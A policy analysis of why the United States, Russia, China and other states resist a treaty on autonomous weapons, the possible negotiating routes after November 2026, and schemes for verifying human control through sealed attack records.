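The United States has changed its policy on autonomous weapons both at home and abroad. In 2023 the Biden administration revised the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 but kept its requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. According to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), the directive also provides for human judgment in checking autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, and for compliance with the law of war and relevant treaties.

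Hegseth's January 2026 strategy left Directive 3000.09 in place but created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive requirements not set by statute. The directive's testing rules are policy rather than statute, so the board could arguably waive some of them. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that barriers to testing and evaluation were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

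The strategy also ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic had refused to drop its contract's limits on lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors.

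This dispute is useful evidence about motives because it had nothing to do with foreign rivals or the UN. The Pentagon told an American company much the same thing that American diplomats have said in Geneva, that the law sets the limits and nobody else may add to them. That consistency suggests the argument about existing law is more than a diplomatic excuse. It also suggests that officials value the argument for the freedom it leaves them, since the government usually gets to interpret the law first.

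Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day before the expert group adopted its report, and the Pentagon had not published a new version by late September. American delegates were negotiating over the role of people in autonomous weapons while their government was rewriting its policy on the same question. This gave them a reason to refuse wording that the new directive might contradict.

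Congress may set its own limits. Just Security reports that by late August, the House and Senate drafts of the annual defence bill required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The drafts also provided for a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, so Congress was not trying to keep the weapons out of service.

Military advantage, a preference for existing law and the wish to keep discretion all fit American conduct over a long period. The first Trump administration rejected a ban, and so did Biden's. The second Trump administration continues to do so. Interests this stable can explain the opposition to a treaty, but they cannot explain what changed:

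| | Under Biden, 2021 to January 2025 | Under Trump, since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding treaty on autonomous weapons | Opposed | Opposed |
| Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons | Voted for two | Voted against two |
| REAIM documents | Endorsed two | Did not endorse the third |
| Voluntary declaration on military AI | Launched and promoted it | Suspended the work |

American leaders' view of international institutions changed in January 2025, although the United States had not become a stronger military power and its weapons had not suddenly become more useful. The Stimson Center noted the difference in tone when American officials at the Security Council rejected global governance of AI. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, contrasts Biden's memorandum, which called for shared international norms, with NSPM-11, which keeps AI testing inside the government.

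Even that cannot be the full explanation. During Trump's first term, the United States helped draft the expert group's 11 Guiding Principles. Le Poidevin quotes a senior diplomat who said in September 2026 that the American position had hardened over the previous six months, well after Trump returned to office. During those months, the war with Iran took place, NSPM-11 was signed and the group neared its final text. Any of these could have contributed. Nearing the final text would have made American delegates tougher even if nothing had changed in Washington, because negotiators often save their objections for the end.

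Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, sees "more continuity than change" in NSPM-11. He points out that experts in both parties have long wanted commanders to remain accountable for AI, and that officials already expected to update Directive 3000.09. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counts Hegseth's strategy as the Pentagon's third of its kind in four years, so the drive for speed probably did not begin with him either. The record as a whole suggests that a different president might bring the United States back to voluntary declarations and the Assembly's discussions, but it gives no reason to expect that president to sign a treaty.

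### Russia

A Russian diplomat told a UN meeting in May 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different". Hiebert quotes the remark but doesn't report what those priorities were. The simplest reading is that they concerned military advantage, since Russia was in the second year of its full-scale war in Ukraine, where both sides rely on drones, and had praised the military advantages of autonomous weapons in Geneva the previous summer.

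This explanation does not fit perfectly, because a protocol would bind only the states that accepted it. Russia could have let others negotiate one and then stayed out, as it did with landmines and cluster munitions. Instead, its delegation spent the night of 20 November refusing to accept the word "negotiate". It may have wanted to prevent a standard that others could use to condemn its conduct in Ukraine, or that could one day become customary law. Russia had nothing to lose in Geneva by holding out, because the consensus rule meant that the majority needed its agreement.

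A South Korean research institute attributed the September deletions to American scepticism about international oversight of AI combined with Russian distrust of Western-led norms, according to ifeng's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). It also suggested that the two governments shared an outlook on arms control as nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council. Russian distrust matches Moscow's complaints about REAIM. The argument about status is weaker, because France also has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat, but it joined the states that were ready to negotiate.

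Taking part in unofficial talks did not make Kozyulin a critic of his government's policy. He sat on the Berlin panel, which advised governments to define minimum requirements for human control. Nine years later he publicly defended a Russian position that removed several such requirements. He may have disagreed with the panel's advice all along, since its members did not have to endorse every recommendation. He told Lenta.ru that some superficial experts in the discussions were more of a hindrance than a help.

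### China

China attends more of these forums than the United States or Russia, and it has almost never voted no. This conduct is consistent with its support for a narrowly defined treaty. It is also consistent with seeking military advantage, because China's armed forces are buying the technology that a broader treaty would limit. Hiebert reports that Georgetown University researchers examined thousands of Chinese military procurement requests issued since 2022. They found work on AI to pilot unmanned combat vehicles and to identify and strike targets on land, at sea and in space.

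The researchers also suggest that China's leaders may want automation because it could make them less dependent on generals they distrust, a motive Chinese diplomats would not mention in Geneva. Xi's campaign against corruption has removed more than half of the top officers since 2022. If the researchers are right, "human control" may mean something different in Beijing, where a system that reliably followed orders from the centre could seem easier to control than an officer.

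China has also benefited from the other powers' objections. As long as Russia and the United States block negotiations, China can support a treaty publicly without finding out what it would have to give up. On 27 September, a report by 谭 for China's official news agency covered the American and Russian deletions in detail. China's own position would be much clearer if the other two withdrew their objections and the parties began to discuss which weapons to ban.

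A desire to protect the veto explains less of China's behaviour. China voted for the General Assembly's exchanges on military AI and supported a permanent UN process, even though the Assembly could outvote it. Resentment at being excluded doesn't explain its selective participation, because the REAIM organisers invited China and it chose not to endorse the last two documents.

### India, Israel and the United Kingdom

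According to Le Poidevin, India supports the American view that existing law is sufficient. India argued in 2022 that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties, and it has long stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Concern about Pakistan and China is a plausible reason for keeping its options open.

Yet India's votes have moved in the opposite direction from America's. India opposed the first General Assembly resolution on these weapons but has opposed none since, even though the resolutions became more demanding. It may have decided that a no vote was an unnecessary embarrassment when it could block any binding text in Geneva, but it has not publicly said why it changed.

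Military advantage seems an obvious motive for Israel's votes on the General Assembly's resolutions, but following its main ally, the United States, is at least as good an explanation. Israel has used AI-enabled targeting more extensively than almost any other country, and its Lavender targeting system was in use from October 2023, yet it only abstained on the resolutions that year and the next. It began voting against them in 2025, when the United States did. The 2025 text was also the first to mention future negotiations, so Israel may have been responding to that.

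The United Kingdom differs most from the other powers. It has rejected a ban since at least 2018 and opposed a binding protocol in 2021, but it voted for the Assembly's resolutions in 2023 and 2024 and did not oppose the later ones. It has also helped to pay for the UN's new centre on AI and security. This record can't be explained by hostility to the UN or a refusal to work without a veto.

Britain votes more like a government that sees some value in rules but doubts the need for a treaty. It has worked with the United States on proposals based on existing law. A treaty without the United States would create a practical problem for Britain, because British forces plan to fight alongside American ones. Just Security warns that rules binding only some NATO members could make it harder for allied forces to operate together. Britain has not given this as its reason, but it would explain why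 Britain is equally reluctant to go ahead without the United States and to join it in voting no.

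## Possible routes to a treaty after November 2026

The expert group's new mandate does not prevent governments from negotiating a treaty elsewhere. On the day the Geneva conference ended, Max Tegmark urged frustrated states to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard" (Future of Life Institute, *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration*, 2026). Løvold also thinks they will have to go elsewhere.

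No government appears to have started a rival process by early December. ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric told the UN Security Council on 24 November that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). But states use such debates to give their views, not to open negotiations. The full General Assembly votes each December on the text its First Committee approved in the autumn. This year's text is only a request that the parties to the weapons convention negotiate.

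The Stockholm peace research institute, in SIPRI (2025), had expected states to decide at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the existing forums. In Geneva they extended one. Governments can still try the other options, and can pursue several at once:

| Route | Who can start it | How it would adopt a text | Likely members | Earliest likely text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group | Already under way | Consensus | Possibly all the major powers | Late 2028 |
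| Conference under Article 8(2) | 65 of the convention's 128 parties | Disputed: consensus or a two-thirds vote | Mostly states that want a treaty | 2028 |
| General Assembly negotiation | A majority of UN members voting | Probably a two-thirds vote | Many of the 130 states that want a treaty | Mid-2028 |
| Stand-alone process | Any group of willing states | Probably a two-thirds vote | The same states, or fewer | Mid-2028 |
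| US-China understanding | The two presidents | Both must agree | The two countries, then any others that accept | No timetable |

The dates are rough. They assume that governments start in 2027 and work about as fast as they did on earlier treaties.

### The expert group until 2028

The expert group is the only one of these forums already working on a text, and the United States, Russia and China all take part. But CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weakness of the November agreement to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel. If any of them still objects in 2028, the group cannot recommend a protocol.

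There is still a case for using the two years. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" debate defines success too narrowly, and that states may agree on more than they realise. If so, the group could work out useful limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets, even while states disagree about the legal form. The article concedes that a more detailed discussion might also make it harder for states to unite. The September session supports that concern, because the text lost several safeguards in the final hours even though the group did not have to decide whether it would be binding.

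Even if the parties adopted a protocol, it would be slow to enter into force. The blinding-laser protocol took about 33 months after its adoption. At that pace, a new protocol adopted in November 2028 would enter into force in the second half of 2031.

Supporters of a treaty can judge the group before 2028. It will have used half its meeting days by 3 September 2027, and by then they should know whether Russia is willing to discuss any prohibition.

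### A conference under Article 8(2)

A majority of the convention's parties can call a conference on a new protocol over the objections of the rest. Article 8(2) of the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980) sets out the procedure:

1. Any party may propose a protocol on a category of conventional weapons that the existing protocols do not cover.
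2. The UN Secretary-General, who is the treaty's depositary, notifies all the parties and asks whether they want a conference.
3. If a majority of at least 18 parties agrees, the Secretary-General must "promptly" convene one and invite all states, including those outside the convention.
4. The conference may agree on a protocol, "with the full participation of all States represented".

A majority is now 65 parties. In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 66 as ready to negotiate. The former American delegate who wrote in Just Security that month also thought the majority probably existed already.

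A margin of one is thin, though, and joining a statement is easier than requesting a conference that the United States and Russia oppose. It may help that an Article 8(2) conference would still be "within the CCW", where the original 42 states said they were ready for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The Secretary-General would have a duty to convene and could not refuse, and this would apply equally to the successor of António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026. Guterres himself would have been unlikely to want to refuse. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that he had asked the November conference to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

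The difficulty is in adopting the protocol at the end of the conference. Under Article 8(2), the conference does this "in the same manner as this Convention", but the article states no voting rule. Opponents of a treaty would argue that this phrase means consensus. Their best evidence is that Article 8(3) uses the same phrase for protocols adopted at a Review Conference, and the parties adopted the laser protocol by consensus at such a conference in 1995.

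Supporters could reply that the phrase refers to the kind of body that adopted the convention, an international conference, not to how it made decisions. If a conference has no agreed rule, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets two-thirds of the states present and voting adopt a text or choose a different rule.

Neither reading is clearly right, so the conference would probably begin with a dispute over its rules of procedure. The November conference failed to adopt any. If supporters won the dispute by a vote, the United States or Russia could deny that the resulting text was a genuine protocol to the convention. That would damage the text's standing, but the text would still bind the states that accepted it.

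Opponents might also argue that autonomous weapons are not a "category" of weapon, since almost any weapon could have autonomous functions. This objection seems weak because the parties have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention for more than a decade.

States outside the convention could negotiate the new protocol, but they would have to join the convention before they could accept it. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and the new one could presumably count as one of them.

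Article 8(2) appeals to treaty supporters mainly because it would put autonomous weapons before all states without abandoning the convention. Its main weakness is that a single state might still be able to veto a treaty at the resulting conference.

### A negotiation started by the General Assembly

The Assembly could set up its own negotiation by majority vote. Even if it treated the question as important enough to need a two-thirds majority, the 130 states that want a treaty would be just enough, because two-thirds of 193 members is 129.

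The closest precedent is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, whose history Human Rights Watch recounts. In 2015, 138 states voted to set up a working group on nuclear disarmament. The group recommended a treaty, and in 2016 the Assembly voted to hold a negotiating conference, with 123 states in favour. The conference met for one week in March 2017 and three weeks in June and July. It was able to adopt the treaty with one state against and one abstaining because its rules required a two-thirds majority rather than consensus.

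According to Human Rights Watch, the nuclear, landmine and cluster munitions treaties each took between seven and fifteen months from the launch of negotiations to adoption. For the nuclear treaty, that figure excludes several years of preparatory conferences and the working group. The long talks in Geneva have served as preparation for a treaty on autonomous weapons, however, and negotiators could start from the elements that every party accepted in September.

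No nuclear-armed state took part in the 2017 negotiations. The United States would probably stay away from an Assembly negotiation too, since it skipped the exchanges on military AI. Russia might take part to limit the damage, as Just Security predicts it would in an Assembly process on military AI.

Some governments say the Assembly should not take up the subject. According to the UN General Assembly record, one delegation in the First Committee's 2023 debate called the expert group "the only and best forum" and said the 11 Guiding Principles confirmed this. But the principles call the convention "an appropriate framework", which, as Human Rights Watch points out, allows for other frameworks.

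Timing is a more serious obstacle. The First Committee has finished its work for 2026, so its next regular chance to start a negotiation is October 2027, a month after the expert group's second session. By then the Assembly may also be setting up a working group on military AI. SIPRI suggested that states may be missing an opportunity to align the two subjects. A single process could cover both autonomous weapons and tools like Lavender that recommend targets to people, and small delegations would have fewer meetings to staff. But it would bring in other disputes about military AI, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons might wait years for agreement on the other issues.

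### A stand-alone process

Willing governments could also negotiate without a UN mandate, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. One government invites others to a conference, where they declare their aim and set a deadline. They then write the treaty over several more meetings.

In the two earlier processes, governments had to endorse the aim before they could take full part in the final talks. Governments that refused could attend the landmine talks in Oslo as observers. This kept opponents from weakening the text as full participants. Both processes allowed a two-thirds vote, but neither needed one. Human Rights Watch thinks the possibility of a vote made delegations more willing to compromise.

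For each of the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, a core group of governments organised the meetings and drafted much of the text. The obvious candidates to do this for autonomous weapons are the seven states that proposed a one-year negotiation in October 2026. Austria, Ireland and Mexico belonged to all three earlier groups, Belgium, Brazil and New Zealand each belonged to one, and Panama belonged to none.

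They also have support outside government. In September, six governments sponsored a forum in New York together with the UN human rights office, the Red Cross, the campaigners and The Elders, a group of former leaders. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin* (2026), ministers and UN officials there called for treaty negotiations at the November conference. Stop Killer Robots, the largest campaign coalition, has said that a binding treaty matters more than where states negotiate it, so it would be unlikely to object to a change of negotiating forum.

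So far these governments have asked for negotiations inside the convention. Norway announced a separate process on cluster munitions in 2006, on the last day of a Review Conference that had failed to agree on negotiations. No government is known to have made a similar announcement in Geneva on 21 November. They may want to try the new mandate first, or perhaps nobody has yet offered to pay for separate conferences.

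If supporters began negotiating in the spring of 2027 and took fifteen months, they would have a treaty in mid-2028, before the expert group reported. That might push the United States and Russia to offer something better in Geneva, or it might equally give them an excuse to say that the supporters had walked out.

### A US-China understanding that others join

The United States and China could begin with an agreement between themselves and later open it to other countries. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a Cold War precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain negotiated it among themselves, and most other countries then joined.

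The two presidents could start this without a vote in any international body. They would first have to write down what they agreed in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions. They could then ask Russia, Britain and France to accept the same text, perhaps at first only for attacks on nuclear command systems, and later invite all other states. The first version would almost certainly be a political commitment rather than a treaty, which would normally need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate.

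An understanding between the United States and China would include two of the most important military powers from the start, which none of the treaty supporters' plans can guarantee. But the two governments would write it to fit the weapons they intend to keep. States that had no part in drafting it would have less reason to consider it fair, and Russia might refuse to join because the other two had set the terms.

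It might also be slow. The two governments took more than a year to agree on the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, even though it limited something neither wanted to do.

### Would a treaty without the major powers be worth having?

Human Rights Watch argues that a strong treaty would influence even governments that never joined, by making it shameful to let a weapon attack without meaningful human control. It also argues that the absence of the main opponents would allow stricter rules, and that a treaty without the major powers could still include states that have the weapons in question. More than half the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions, and two-thirds of those that had made or used them, took part in negotiating the treaty that banned them.

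The landmine and cluster munitions treaties changed what their members did, but their effect on countries that did not join is hard to prove.

The former American delegate in Just Security raises two other dangers, a "fracturing" of the law of war and trouble within NATO. Suppose 90 states accept a treaty requiring human control over every autonomous weapon. Each of them may think the law of war already required this. A government outside the treaty could answer that a new treaty would then have been unnecessary, so its own forces must be free to use these weapons without human control. The treaty's drafters could state that they were only clarifying existing law, but outsiders would not have to accept this.

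A treaty that only some allies joined could complicate joint operations. If Belgium joined and the United States did not, a Belgian officer at a joint headquarters might be asked for the position of an enemy column, to be passed to an American system that picks its own targets. The landmine and cluster munitions treaties forbid members to help anyone do what the treaties ban. If a new treaty did the same, the officer might have to refuse. The cluster munitions treaty partly solves this problem by letting members take part in operations with allies that have not joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the exception, but this would let members help with attacks they have renounced.

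The choice of forum also affects whether a state must follow a treaty's rules against an enemy that does not. Members of the mine treaty must obey it even against an enemy that lays mines. Article 7 of the weapons convention is more reciprocal: if one side in a war has not accepted a protocol, the states that have accepted it must still follow its rules toward one another, but toward the outsider only if it accepts and applies them.

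A protocol under the convention would therefore not, by itself, oblige Estonia to restrain its autonomous weapons against Russia unless Russia did likewise. Russia's neighbours left the mine treaty because they feared being bound by limits that Russia did not share, so this condition might make such a protocol easier for NATO members to accept. But the rules could then stop applying in the wars where civilians most need them. Negotiators could write a stricter rule into the protocol, but they would lose some of the cautious states.

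A treaty among willing states would most likely change what its members buy, build and export, and change Russian, American and Chinese conduct much less. France, Brazil and Norway, which all have arms industries, are among the governments that have been ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, so the objection that such a treaty would bind only states without autonomous weapons is too strong. Russia's resistance in November also suggests that it expected such a treaty to have some effect.

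### Checking a rule about software

Any of these agreements would be easier to defend if the parties could tell whether others were complying. Inspecting the weapons would not establish this, because a government can change a drone's software after the inspectors leave, and the software that tracks a target for a human pilot may also be able to choose targets itself.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking how armies use weapons instead of what the weapons contain. A state would have to be able to show afterwards that a person had controlled a particular attack. In outline, the scheme works like this:

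1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator saw and did, and when.
2. A computer calculates a cryptographic hash from the record, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the record later. Nobody can work out the record's contents from the code.
3. The state keeps the record secret but commits itself to the code, for instance by giving it to the treaty's organisation.
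4. If someone questions the attack, the state shows the record to inspectors, who recalculate the code and compare.

The sealed code prevents a government from inventing or editing the evidence after an accusation. It also lets the government keep most of its records secret, because inspectors need to open only a few.

Inspectors might detect violations by checking records for a small sample of attacks. Suppose one attack in a hundred was illegally autonomous and has no genuine record. If inspectors pick *n* attacks at random and ask for the records, their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99*ⁿ*. With 69 requests the chance is about 50 percent, and with 138 it is about 75 percent. If only one attack in a thousand was illegal, inspectors would need 693 requests for a 50 percent chance.

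These figures are optimistic. Inspectors would need a full list of attacks to choose from, and a government that wanted to cheat would leave the illegal ones off. The victims could report some of them, but in a war with thousands of drones it may be impossible to tell which drone caused which explosion. A state could also stage a recording in advance, with an operator pretending to choose the target. And because the check comes after the attack, it would deter cheating only if exposure hurt the state more than the attack had helped it.

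The scheme also has a weakness that encryption cannot fix, because a record can prove that someone pressed a button but not that the person thought about it. Hasty approvals like those reported with Lavender could therefore pass inspection. The records would at least show how long the operator had looked, so a treaty that set a minimum standard of review could use them.

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements does not deal with autonomous weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six ways for states to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. The paper focuses on data centres with thousands of advanced chips, and warns that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not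 been seriously tested.

Chip monitoring would be of little use for small drones, which can run their targeting software on one cheap processor. A government could hardly attach a monitoring device to every drone it expects to lose. Whistleblowers might be more useful, because many engineers and soldiers would have to know about a large secret programme. But they would need to be able to speak safely, which is much less likely in Russia or China than in the Netherlands.

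The expert group's drafts of 2025 and 2026 suggest a more modest approach. Some of their measures describe behaviour that outsiders could observe, such as a weapon ending its search after a set time or shutting down on command. A government could demonstrate this at a test range without handing over the weapon's code. The demonstration would prove that the weapon can operate within the limit, but not that soldiers will keep the limit switched on in a war.

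Sealed records might be most useful between the United States and China, which already want to prevent an accident. If one government told the other over a hotline that an AI system had acted without authority, a record sealed before the crisis would be better evidence than the government's word. For this to work, both sides would have to agree beforehand on what the record should contain and how quickly they would share it.

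Many states would join a treaty on autonomous weapons that had no inspections, just as they joined the protocol on blinding laser weapons, which has none. It is still unknown whether verification would persuade the United States, Russia or China to join, but better verification technology would at least make it harder to use the risk of cheating as an excuse for staying out.

### Work for unofficial experts

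Experts could build and test a sealed-record system without waiting for a mandate. American and Chinese engineers might run a hundred mock attacks with a few unarmed drones at a test range in a third country. An operator would choose the target in some attacks and software would choose it in the others. Each team would then try to work out from the other's records whether a person or software had chosen each target, and to fool the other team with forged records. If the forgeries succeeded, governments would learn at little expense that the records could be faked.

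The seismic stations of 1986 are the obvious model, but drone engineers would be handling technology that both governments restrict. They would need export permits and probably official approval, and they would learn little about the weapons the two armies actually use.

The other jobs depend more on the route:

| Route | What unofficial talks could supply | What they could not supply |
|---|---|---|
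| Expert group | Wording for disputed passages, and a frank account of why each power objects | Permission from Moscow to negotiate |
| Article 8(2) conference | A joint opinion by lawyers from rival states on the voting rule, and a draft protocol | The 65 parties needed to call it |
| General Assembly | Definitions that separate autonomous weapons from tools that recommend targets | American attendance, or the votes |
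| Stand-alone process | Draft text, and contact with experts from absent powers on terms they might later accept | The powers' signatures |
| US-China understanding | A shared definition of human control, verification trials, and reassurance about motives | The presidents' interest, or the armed forces' cooperation |

A shared definition is probably the most urgent of these, because every route needs one. The Brookings-Tsinghua group has already compared the terms the two governments use. It could now take twenty realistic cases, such as a drone that loses contact with its operator after launch, and record whether each side thinks a person is still in control. Diplomats could use the disagreements as well as the agreements, because they would then know which sentences in a draft the two sides interpret differently.

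Russia is the largest gap in the unofficial talks. Inviting more Russians would be worthwhile even if they only explained what Moscow fears from a treaty. It would be difficult while the war in Ukraine continues, and a Russian expert who spoke freely could face consequences at home.

Experts can also have a tested method and a draft text ready in case a later American president wants a treaty or an accident frightens both Washington and Beijing. This would save officials months of work, but it would not make a government want limits on a weapon it believes it needs.
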